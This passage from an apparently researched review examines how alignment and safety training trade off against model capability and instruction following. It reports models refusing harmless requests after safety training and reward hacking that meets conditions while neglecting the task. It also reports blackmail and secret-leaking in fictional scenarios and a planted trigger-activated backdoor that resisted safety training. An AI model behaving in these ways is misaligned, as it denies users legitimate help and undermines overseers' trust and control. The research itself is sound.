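Desai and colleagues also found that two benchmarks with the same scoring format, such as a language model grading free-form answers, tended to rank models similarly even if they were supposed to measure different things. A shared format predicted agreement better than a shared subject did. This is a problem for every study of this kind. In the 2024 study, most of the capability benchmarks are multiple-choice and the jailbreak tests are not, so the difference in format may explain some of the apparent independence of jailbreak resistance from capability.

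Even with capability set aside, safety is not a single quality. Using the data published with *Safetywashing*, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports that many of the benchmarks with low capability correlations also barely correlate with each other, apart from three jailbreak tests. A developer who improves a model's score on one of these benchmarks can't assume that its scores on the others will improve too.

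Results for agents are less settled. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four agent-safety benchmarks. Across seven models, recognizing harmless behaviour in other agents' records had a correlation of −0.64 with refusing or failing to complete harmful tasks, which looked like a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, so comparisons of a handful of models deserve little weight.

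The results depended on the choice of score as well as the choice of models. Wang and colleagues' score had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, when it counted a model's success on both harmful and harmless records, but only 0.16 when it counted just the harmless ones. Another of their benchmarks, AgentHarm, counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an incompetent agent can score well.

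Wang and colleagues also compared models' capability with how often they avoided blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. Across 21 models, more capable models tended to behave worse (a correlation of −0.44). Across 40 models, the correlation was only −0.16, but the change could have been due to chance. Among models from the same developer, the correlation averaged close to zero, and developers whose models were similarly capable differed in safety.

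That pattern suggests that much depends on what a developer does. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), differences in capability accounted for under 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). The institute likewise attributes strong safeguards mostly to the effort companies put into building and testing them. Its experts needed about 40 times as much effort to defeat the better defended of two leading systems released six months apart.

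### Whether stronger models follow instructions better

Recent models have more scores for instruction following than for any other part of controllability. Strong models can score much higher than weak ones. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) had models write documents from an outline, with conditions on particular sections, such as writing one in German. GPT-5.5 scored 0.96, while GPT-5 nano, a much smaller OpenAI model, scored 0.59.

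*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) gave 15 models between one and twelve conditions at a time and checked each condition with a simple program. GPT-5.2 met all of its conditions in 18.8% of tasks, GPT-5.4 Pro in 23.2% and GPT-5.5 in 64.2%. Anthropic's models also improved, from 17.3% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 49.6% for Claude 4.7 Opus.

These jumps arise partly because probabilities multiply. Vasileva found that failures on different conditions were nearly independent, so a model that meets each condition 90% of the time will meet seven at once only about 48% of the time (0.9⁷). Raising 90% to 95% lifts that to about 70%. A small gain in reliability on each condition can therefore look like a large gain in obedience. Even GPT-5.5 fell below 50% at seven conditions, and 12 of the 15 models fell below it at three or fewer.

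Instructions with conditions nested inside other conditions are even harder for models to follow. On *IFHierBench* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 74.7% on the shallowest tasks and 6.0% on the deepest. Only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 kept a meaningful score at a depth of three, apparently because they reasoned through the conditions before answering. However, results on the MathIF benchmark suggest that training for reasoning can also make models worse at following instructions.

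Among the leading models, the more capable ones are not reliably better at following instructions. IFBench tests whether models can follow unusual instructions, such as never starting two neighbouring words with the same letter. Ai2, the research institute that built it, published scores in May 2026 alongside a general capability index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The table shows some of these figures beside Vasileva's results.

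| Model | General index | IFBench | All conditions met (Vasileva) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 75.9% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57 | 54–59% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 77.1% | 39.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | – | 77.2% | 24.1% |

Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on the general index, but Gemini scored at least 18 points higher on IFBench. Claude scored higher on Vasileva's test, so the two instruction-following tests rank the models in opposite order. Part of the reversal may have occurred because Gemini did not mark where its answer began and ended in more than half of Vasileva's tasks. This omission was itself a missed constraint, and it could also have left stray text in the graded answer.

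xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest IFBench score in May, at 82.9%. Its successor, Grok 4.3, led Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* in November 2026 with 83.3%, although Artificial Analysis may not have tested every new model.

Goldstein and colleagues' results from October 2026 also show no clear order among the top models. Averaged over tasks with and without an outline, Kimi K3 scored 0.90, GPT-5.5 0.84, Claude Opus 4.8 0.81, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.80 and Claude Fable 5 0.76, so OpenAI's newer model did slightly worse than its predecessor. Without an outline, when every condition applied to the whole document, the small GPT-5 nano and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.71. A language model graded some of the conditions and agreed only moderately well with human graders, so the smaller gaps may mean little. Still, nano's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that obedience simply grows with capability.

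All of these benchmarks test whether models miss constraints, mostly in writing tasks, and none tests for overreach. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis gives a commercial explanation for the uneven scores. He says developers put heavy effort into training for coding and tool use because gains there carry over to many other tasks. Complex instruction following overlaps little with those skills, he says, so it rarely improves as a by-product.

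## Experiments in which training to follow instructions made models more useful

Other researchers have tested a single model before and after training it to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, which produced InstructGPT by further training OpenAI's GPT-3, a model that had learned only to continue text. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 replied with three more ideas for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

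### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to requests. The contractors made up most of the requests themselves, and the rest came from OpenAI's customers. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers to about 13,000 requests.

The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 requests, most of which came from customers. OpenAI used the rankings to train a *reward model*, a separate network that takes a request and an answer and outputs a score. The difference between two answers' scores predicts how often people will prefer the higher-scoring one, and a one-point difference corresponds to about 73% of the time.

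The last stage was reinforcement learning, with the reward model as the grader. Training adjusted the model's weights to increase this quantity:

E[r(x, y) − β·log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))] + γ·E[log π(z)]

Here x is a request, y is the model's answer, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. E means an average over many cases.

The term after the minus sign is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which had learned from the demonstrations. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model. If training has made an answer 100 times as likely, the logarithm is about 4.6. OpenAI set β to 0.02, so the penalty is about 0.09, which is small next to a one-point gain in reward. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, and a model that drifts too far can produce answers that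 score well without being good.

In the final term, z is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining text. The term rewards the model for still predicting such text well, and γ sets the term's weight.

### What the raters preferred

Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. GPT-3 does better if its prompt includes examples of instructions and good responses, so two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best prompt of this kind. Raters still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given the best prompt they found. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

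InstructGPT also followed explicit constraints more often, such as a two-paragraph limit. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that their models were more reliable and "easier to control". The models did worse when a request contained several constraints, a weakness that Vasileva still found in much stronger models four years later.

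It is less clear that InstructGPT was more *capable*. OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), described the training as unlocking abilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining. The preference results fit this description, because a good prompt alone closed part of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. If capability is what a model can do when it tries, the training mostly changed what the model tried to do.

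### The alignment tax

Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had already looked for an alignment tax in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They measured it without any training, by placing 14 sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant before each task. On two tests of Python programming, this long prompt made small models perform worse but improved those with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, models of every size did slightly worse with the prompt. Askell and colleagues warned that stronger interventions might reduce performance more.

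InstructGPT's training did cost more. The table gives scores out of 100 for the 175-billion-parameter models when each question came with worked examples.

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-3 | InstructGPT without the pretraining term | InstructGPT with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 | Answering questions about a passage | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | Reasoning about numbers in a passage | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
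| WMT 2015 | Translating French into English | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a scene continues | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The pretraining term recovered most of the losses, and on HellaSwag the model ended up ahead of GPT-3. Raters liked its answers about as much as before. The term doubled training time, because the model had to process eight pretraining examples for every answer it gave. Ouyang and colleagues also tried a faster alternative, a stronger penalty for drifting, but raising its coefficient β a hundredfold on the smallest model did not remove the losses.

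The pretraining term also restored less of the lost performance when the questions came without worked examples. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, and InstructGPT scored only 15.2 even with the pretraining term. A model trained only on the contractors' demonstrations scored 15.8, so imitating the contractors was probably enough to cause most of the decline. Some of the decline could reflect style, since DROP scores an answer by how closely its words match a short expected answer, and the contractors wrote their answers for people to read.

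InstructGPT showed this tax even though OpenAI had not trained it to refuse harmful requests. That counts against the conjecture by Siddiqui and colleagues that most of the tax comes from imposing limits. The success of the pretraining term points instead to forgetting. Training the model on one kind of task made it worse at others, which a developer can largely prevent by training it on both.

Three months after OpenAI's announcement, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the alignment tax depended on model size. After reinforcement learning, their small models scored much worse on standard benchmarks. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters scored better when the prompt included no examples and about the same when it did. Bai and colleagues called this an "alignment bonus". Training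 programming models on ordinary conversations also made the large ones modestly better at writing code, though a suitable prompt helped slightly more.

Size cannot be the whole explanation, because the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT was more than three times as large as Anthropic's largest model and still got worse on some benchmarks. The two companies used mostly different benchmarks, but on HellaSwag, which both used, Anthropic's large models improved, while OpenAI's got worse until OpenAI added the pretraining term. Bai and colleagues suggest that their results may also reflect the training data, which may have suited large models best because people had given feedback on answers from 52-billion-parameter models.

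### Obedience as a selling point

In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default in its API, the first time it had applied its alignment research to a product. Training the largest InstructGPT model took about 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. This training improved answers more than making the model 100 times larger did. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models.

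The kind of requests used in training also mattered. Other researchers had trained models on collections of academic tasks rewritten as instructions, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on two of these collections for comparison. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the two resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. Academic collections contain many classification tasks and short-answer questions, which made up only about 18% of requests from OpenAI's customers. About 57% of the customers' requests were for open-ended writing and brainstorming.

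A low alignment tax also mattered commercially. OpenAI noted that companies are less likely to adopt an alignment technique if it makes a model worse at tasks people care about. A high tax would reward companies for selling less aligned but more capable models. If the tax is close to zero, the same training run can make a company's product both better and more obedient, and a competitor gains nothing by skipping it. Bai and colleagues said there was little reason to deploy a model without such training.

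### Limits that users would rather see ignored

This commercial incentive covers only part of controllability. The raters stood in for customers with ordinary requests, and a customer who asks for a two-paragraph summary wants one of that length. Following instructions is part of a good answer to such requests, so the preference results were very unlikely to show a conflict between following instructions and being useful.

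Because InstructGPT was easier for users to direct, it was also easier to misuse for things its developer would like to prevent. OpenAI told its raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, but helpfulness to the user first during training. As a result, InstructGPT usually did what it was told even when that could cause harm. Asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 produced a list of unrelated questions, while InstructGPT suggested targeting quiet aisles and switching bar codes. When the researchers instructed the largest models to be as biased and offensive as possible, an automatic grader gave InstructGPT's text an average toxicity score of 0.40, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3's.

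Bai and colleagues at Anthropic measured the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. They collected one set of comparisons in which people picked the more helpful answer and another in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful answer, and one trained only on harmlessness did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful answer. So a developer who trains a model only on what users find helpful is probably rewarding it for ignoring limits on harmful answers.

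Training on both sets worked much better, and it worked best in larger models. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a reward model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Someone other than the user still has to set the limits. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a small amount of safety data improves refusals with little loss on standard benchmarks, but too much makes models refuse safe requests that resemble unsafe ones.

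The InstructGPT experiment also provides no evidence about whether people can stop or correct a model. In its reinforcement learning stage, each exercise consisted of one request and one answer, so nobody interrupted the model during a task or told it to undo something.

### How large the tax is now

Recent studies of general assistants mostly find that alignment training lowers capability scores by a few percentage points, and the size of the drop depends heavily on how the developer trains the model. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained two existing assistants on people's choices between more and less harmful answers. Llama 3.1 8B's average score on five tests, covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and instruction following, fell by 5.4 points, and Qwen2.5 7B's fell by 1.5.

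Kim and colleagues then kept only 5% of the training pairs. They removed pairs whose answers differed greatly in length, pairs where the model already strongly favoured one answer, and pairs worded much like general test questions. The losses fell to 0.9 and 0.1 points. Much of this reduction came from training on less data, since the losses also fell to 1.1 and 0.7 with a random 5%. But the selected pairs raised Llama's agreement with people's choices more, by 10.8 points, compared with 7.0 for the random sample and 8.7 for the full data.

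An average score can hide a large loss in one skill. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), strengthening the alignment of a Qwen2.5 7B model lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 71.4 to 69.3 and on school mathematics problems from 82.2 to 65.5. The same change lowered a Llama model's mathematics score by only about two points. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tried to encourage good behaviour earlier, through the pretraining data, and found an average loss of 2 to 4 points, with knowledge and instruction following largely unaffected. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together and not assume that a loss is unavoidable.

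Some losses don't show up in benchmark scores. For example, aligned models tend to give less varied answers, which matters more for fiction than for arithmetic. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) found that models write more predictably than professionals, and that alignment training adds less to this gap in larger models.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) measured how much computation and training data it took to correct Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, while keeping each model's general knowledge score within two points of its starting value. For answers that expressed risky dispositions, such as a wish for power, the computation needed grew as N^0.48, where N is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large therefore needed about three times as much computation but about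 a third as many training examples. The smallest model often lost too much knowledge to count as corrected, much like the small models in Anthropic's 2022 study.

This advantage of size came mostly from the lower end of the range, and among the largest models the effort may have grown as fast as the models did. Canale also planted a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger would set off. When the developer knew the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at every size tested, but without that knowledge, safety training on up to 4,096 examples failed at four of the five sizes.

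Canale makes no claim about the strongest current models, and the other studies of benchmark losses used much smaller ones. Their results may not apply to models trained to reason at length. Teaching such models to refuse harmful requests can weaken their reasoning, a loss known as the safety tax.

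## Experiments in which training for reasoning weakened obedience

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers teach this mainly by fine-tuning a model on long chains of thought from a stronger model, or by using reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, where a program rewards the model if its final answer is right. A program that only compares the final number with an answer key can't mark an answer down for ignoring a two-paragraph limit, as InstructGPT's raters could.

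### A maths test with conditions attached

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, built a benchmark called MathIF to find out how well reasoning models follow instructions while solving problems. It has 420 maths problems, from primary-school exercises to recent competition questions, each with one, two or three conditions attached. The conditions come from a list of 15, such as word limits, forbidden words and fixed closing phrases, and a short program can check each of them. An illustrative prompt with three of these conditions would be:

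> A train travels at 60 miles an hour for two and a half hours. How far does it go? Use exactly three bullet points and no commas. End with the phrase "Any other questions?"

Suppose a model correctly answers 150 miles, uses three bullet points and ends with the right phrase, but breaks the third condition by beginning with "First, multiply". It gets full marks for the maths. Its "soft" score for obedience is 2/3 because it met two of the three conditions, and its "hard" score is 0 because a hard score requires meeting all of them. The MathIF obedience scores below are hard scores.

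Fu and colleagues tested 23 open reasoning models. The best, Qwen3-14B, met all the conditions on 50.71% of problems. Models obeyed less often on harder problems. Qwen3-32B scored 73% on the primary-school problems and 18% on the competition ones. Part of that gap may come from the test's limit of 16,384 tokens (word fragments) per response. Some long attempts may have been cut off before reaching an answer.

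Adding conditions also made 21 of the 23 models worse at maths. Qwen3-14B solved 71.43% of the problems without conditions and 64.29% with them. The score of a distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 59.76% to 36.43%. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) reports similar interference and looks for its causes in how developers train models.

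Fu and colleagues also point out that few responses were both correct and obedient, and infer that models often sacrifice one goal for the other. This inference is weaker than it seems, because Qwen3-0.6B solved 32% of the problems with conditions and obeyed on 28%, so about 9% of its responses would be both even if correctness and obedience were unrelated.

### Obedience before and after training

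The training experiments are better evidence. Fu and colleagues started with the pretrained-only version of Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned it on about 18,000 correct chains of thought from a larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B, then applied reinforcement learning on maths problems. They also tried reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning.

| Training given to Qwen2.5-7B | Met every condition (MathIF) | Average on five maths benchmarks |
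|---|---|---|
| None | 15.95% | 13.59% |
| Fine-tuning | 7.86% | 23.10% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 7.62% | 32.82% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 10.48% | 28.39% |
| Reinforcement learning alone, with a format reward | 14.52% | 24.80% |

After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the model's maths score had more than doubled, but the number of problems on which it obeyed had fallen from 67 to 32. Nearly all of that drop came from the fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning then added almost ten points to the maths score and lowered the obedience count by one.

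The loss was much smaller in some other models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was already specialized for maths. Its score on the maths benchmarks rose from 20.68% to 40.65%, while its obedience fell from 9.76% to 8.57%, a difference of five problems that could be due to chance.

None of these models followed instructions well to begin with, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens to a finished assistant. To test that, Fu and colleagues compared three existing assistants with reasoning models that other developers had built from them and that people might actually use. The losses on IFEval, the general test of checkable instructions, were large. Llama 3.3 70B scored 90.38% and its reasoning version scored 78.74%. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 80.96%, and s1-32B, made by fine-tuning it on a small set of chains of thought, scored 58.04%.

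### Longer reasoning

Fu and colleagues suspected that longer reasoning was part of the cause. In three of their models, obedience fell as the chain of thought grew longer. This alone proves little, because hard problems produce longer reasoning and may also reduce obedience in other ways. They therefore lengthened the reasoning themselves by adding the word "Wait" each time a small model was about to end its reasoning. The share of conditions the model met fell steadily as they raised the number of interruptions from two to eight.

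They also trained the same small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with different limits on response length. Responses that exceeded the limit received no reward.

| Limit during training | Met every condition (MathIF) | Average on five maths benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.14% | 36.13% |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.05% | 28.73% |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.43% | 36.32% |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.91% | 40.03% |
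| 8,000 tokens | 14.29% | 39.82% |

The shortest limit made the model slightly more obedient but much worse at maths. The longest limit made it less obedient than the 4,000-token limit did, without making it any better at maths.

Training for reasoning may weaken obedience because a long chain of thought separates the user's condition from the final answer by a lot of text. To test this, Fu and colleagues repeated the condition at the end of the reasoning, just before the model answered. Qwen3-32B then met all its conditions on 59.29% of problems, up from 43.81%, but its share of correct answers fell from 70.00% to 63.81%. The tradeoff was worse for the smaller models. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gained less than five points in obedience and lost more than nine in correctness.

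*When Thinking Fails* (2025) offers some support for this explanation. It reports that reasoning can reduce instruction following across 15 models, and that models draw less on the words of the constraint while writing an answer if they have reasoned first. How far back in a conversation an instruction appears seems to matter less. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, gave 14 models conversations of four to ten user turns, with conditions stated at different points. Models broke early conditions no more often than recent ones, and mainly had trouble meeting several at once. A model's own reasoning may weaken the effect of an instruction in a way that earlier messages do not.

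Reasoning can also help a model obey. Some models let users turn reasoning on or off, so researchers can compare the two modes without changing any weights. When Xu and colleagues turned it on in Qwen3.5 27B, the share of tasks on which the model met every format condition rose from 22.3% to 37.6%. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) makes the same comparison on IFEval with nine models. All five Qwen3 models did worse with reasoning, by 0.55 to 3.52 percentage points. Of the four Hunyuan models, made by Tencent, three did better and one stayed level.

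These average changes were small, but in the Qwen3 models, 10% to 20% of prompts switched from pass to fail or the reverse. Reasoning helped with conditions that require planning, such as counting something across the whole answer, and hurt with exact-form conditions, which a single stray word or punctuation mark can break. The pattern also held in all four Hunyuan models. In the Qwen3 models, the loss on exact-form conditions was 8.5 points overall but only about 2 points when Senthil Kumar compared answers of similar length, so changes in the length of the final answer caused much of the loss. MathIF has several exact-form conditions, such as a ban on commas, so it may make reasoning look worse for obedience than it generally is.

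Some instructions directly conflict with reasoning. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer with no working. With its thinking mode switched off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still showed explicit reasoning in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. Across five models, a strict order to give only the answer raised compliance from almost zero to about 40% and cut accuracy by about 15 points. This trade-off is unsurprising, because the user has forbidden the reasoning that the model relies on to answer correctly.

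Models are also bad at following instructions about how to reason, such as to reason in a particular language. *ReasonIF* (2025) found that fewer than 25% of the chains of thought from several open models obeyed such instructions. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* (Lee, He and colleagues) reports that this obedience increases with model size but decreases with more reinforcement learning.

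### Models that did well at both

Among the 23 models, those with higher maths scores tended to be more obedient, so better reasoning does not always come with less obedience. The rank correlation between maths scores without conditions and obedience on MathIF is about 0.84. Qwen3-32B had the highest maths score and the third-highest obedience score, and Qwen3-14B, the most obedient model, tied for second in maths. Fu and colleagues write in their abstract that models that reason more effectively often struggle to comply, which fits their training experiments but not this comparison.

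The two results are compatible. Reasoning training can make a given model less obedient, while a developer that starts with a better model, or trains it for more than maths, ends up with a model that is better at both reasoning and obedience. The models in the comparison differ in size, pretraining and amount of instruction training. Size alone does not explain the pattern, since a 70-billion-parameter distilled model obeyed slightly less often than Qwen3-4B.

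Two models with 32 billion parameters differed much more in obedience than in problem-solving. Qwen3-32B solved 72.62% of the problems without conditions, and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B solved 65.48%. But Qwen3-32B obeyed the conditions on 43.81% of problems, and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B on only 15.47%. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, so it had not first been taught to follow instructions.

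### Whether the reward is to blame

Fu and colleagues describe the trade-off as inherent, but their results are also consistent with a less pessimistic explanation, that the models became less obedient because nothing in the training rewarded obedience.

The format reward in the first table is one piece of evidence. It gave the model a bonus of 0.1 for separating its reasoning from its answer with special tags. Although this was unrelated to the conditions in MathIF, it brought obedience back from 10.48% to 14.52%, close to the original 15.95%. The maths score was 3.6 points lower than without the bonus, but still 11 points above its starting level. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, obedience ended slightly above its starting level. However, the bonus made almost no difference to the two maths-specialist models, and it is only an indirect test because it did not reward following users'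 instructions.

In *Beyond the Trade-off*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct experiment. They trained existing reasoning models on a mixture of maths problems, science questions and requests with up to five conditions, and rewarded them for answering correctly and for meeting the conditions. A program checked conditions such as a required format, and a separate reward model judged those that a program cannot check, such as imitating an author's style. They trained the reward model on pairs of responses from the reasoning model, one written with the condition in the request and one without, assuming that the first was more likely to meet the condition.

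DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, rose from 61.7% to 71.7%, while its average on six tests of reasoning and knowledge stayed at 52.0%. Its scores on two sets of competition maths problems fell by 1.3 and 2.7 points, but gains on the other tests offset this. On Collie, a benchmark whose conditions were unlike those in training, it improved by only 1.8 points, so some of the ten-point gain on IFEval probably came from practice at familiar kinds of instruction.

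This is good evidence against a law, at least for small models and conditions of this sort. A developer that rewards both goals can improve one while roughly holding the other steady, but it still has to choose the reward carefully. Goldstein and colleagues found that training on simple checkable conditions alone often led to *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score in a way the developer did not intend. Their models met the conditions but neglected the task. To prevent this, they based most of the reward on the document's required content, so that a perfectly formatted but empty document scores close to zero.

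Narrower corrections may also help. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) uses an editor to find the first place where a chain of thought breaks an instruction and rewrite that passage, then trains the model only on the rewritten passage. This improved obedience while largely preserving the model's other skills.

### The safety tax

Refusing harmful requests is a different kind of controllability from respecting word limits, because a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon follows its developer's rules by disobeying its user. Training a model to refuse could therefore weaken its reasoning even if training it to respect word limits did not.

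Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Safety Tax* with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from an ordinary Qwen assistant. They fine-tuned it on two versions of a dataset of 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses. The responses in DirectRefusal had a short, fixed chain of thought followed by a refusal, while those in SafeChain had long chains of thought from another reasoning model. The table gives the average score on three reasoning benchmarks and the share of 1,000 harmful test questions that drew a harmful answer.

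| Model | Reasoning | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 40.76% | 16.70% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.40% | 60.40% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.49% | 0.80% |
| After SafeChain | 56.31% | 30.80% |

The reasoning training more than tripled the rate of harmful answers. DirectRefusal then nearly eliminated them, but left the model worse at reasoning than the original assistant. SafeChain lowered the reasoning score by 7 points and left the model giving harmful answers almost twice as often as the original assistant. The harmfulness score covers some mild cases, including a request for a Spanish swear word, so it does not measure danger alone.

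The loss of capability varied between models. SafeChain lowered a distilled DeepSeek model's score on a science benchmark by only 1 point, but it also reduced harmful answers by less, from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO-32B, lost 8 points on that benchmark and became no safer.

Huang and colleagues describe the trade-off as seemingly unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training in this way. But they adjusted all of the model's weights using only safety examples, with no maths or science problems to maintain its reasoning. Mixing pretraining text into the training of InstructGPT had recovered most of a similar loss in performance.

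### Attempts to remove the safety tax

Three methods published in 2026 reduce the tax, and two of them come close to eliminating it on reasoning benchmarks.

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected that the damage came from training a model on text unlike its own. They had the model rewrite each safety example in its own words, then fine-tuned it on the rewrites. If a rewrite was too long or became commentary on the task, they used the original example instead.

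For s1.1-7B, average reasoning accuracy was 57.8% before safety training, 18.5% after ordinary training on DirectRefusal and 48.7% after training on the rewritten version. The rewriting recovered about three-quarters of the loss, and the rate of harmful answers rose only from 1.2% to 1.9%. It worked less well with other datasets, recovering a little over half of the loss with R1-ACT and only about a fifth with STAR-1, where accuracy went from 40.7% to 44.1%. Xie and colleagues also found that as few as ten examples were enough to make the model refuse effectively, which suggests that it could already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

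Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, relied on the same idea and had the model write its safety examples from scratch. They told the model that each request was harmful and that it should refuse, recorded its reasoning and response, and discarded anything that a separate safety classifier flagged as unsafe. They then added the model's normal responses to harmless requests and fine-tuned it on all the examples, with the hint about harmfulness and refusal removed from the prompts.

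On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful answers fell from 38.21% to 9.63%, while its reasoning average rose from 74.47% to 77.18%. Qwen3-8B also improved on both. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, dropped about one point in its reasoning average and still gave harmful answers 40% of the time. The experiments tested only single requests on models of up to 8 billion parameters, so they do not cover agents working on long tasks.

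Lee, Park and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on DirectRefusal, which lowered its reasoning average by just 0.2 points. The same kind of data had cut s1.1-32B's score almost in half. One likely reason for the difference is that they trained Qwen3-4B with LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. If so, part of the original safety tax came from how heavily the researchers trained s1.1-32B, not from refusal itself. But after training on DirectRefusal, Qwen3-4B refused 32% of harmless requests that sounded suspicious, up from 0.8%.

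The third method, described by Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, uses reinforcement learning and deals with the conflict at each training step. Let g_s be the direction in which the safety examples would move the model's weights, and g_r the direction for the reasoning examples. If their inner product ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is negative, a step towards safety is partly a step away from good reasoning. The method then replaces g_s with

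g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²)·g_r

which removes the conflicting part and keeps the rest. For example, if g_r is (1, 0) and g_s is (−1, 2), the inner product is −1 and the corrected direction is (0, 2). The guarantee is only approximate, since it holds exactly for vanishingly small steps and training takes larger ones.

A 14-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 65.80% to 94.28%, while its average on maths, coding and general knowledge went from 73.35% to 73.84%. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 0.7 points of general ability, and DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, lost 1.3 points on a knowledge test. But the correction may only partly explain why general ability held up. When Sun and colleagues left it out of the 7-billion-parameter model's training, the model scored about 2.5 points lower on a maths test and 1 point lower on a coding test. Ordinary reinforcement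 learning with a single safety reward had lowered that model's general ability by less than 4 points.

The larger loss was in the model's willingness to answer harmless requests. Before safety training, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.67% of harmless requests in three tests designed to provoke needless refusals. The version with the highest safety scores refused 47.67%. Adding harmless requests to the training data reduced this to 22.33%, with slightly lower safety scores. Reasoning benchmarks don't measure this loss because their questions raise no safety concerns. Siddiqui and colleagues conjectured that teaching a model limits harms its performance more than teaching it to follow intentions, and these results fit that conjecture better than the InstructGPT results did. They also suggest that the size of the loss depends heavily on how the developer teaches the limits.

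### Tests on leading models

No one appears to have published a before-and-after test of the trade-off between reasoning and obedience for a leading 2026 model. Outsiders cannot easily run one because they would need the model as it was before its reasoning training, and companies normally release only the finished version. The largest model in any of these training experiments is DeepSeek-R1, which dates from January 2025, and that experiment was about refusals.

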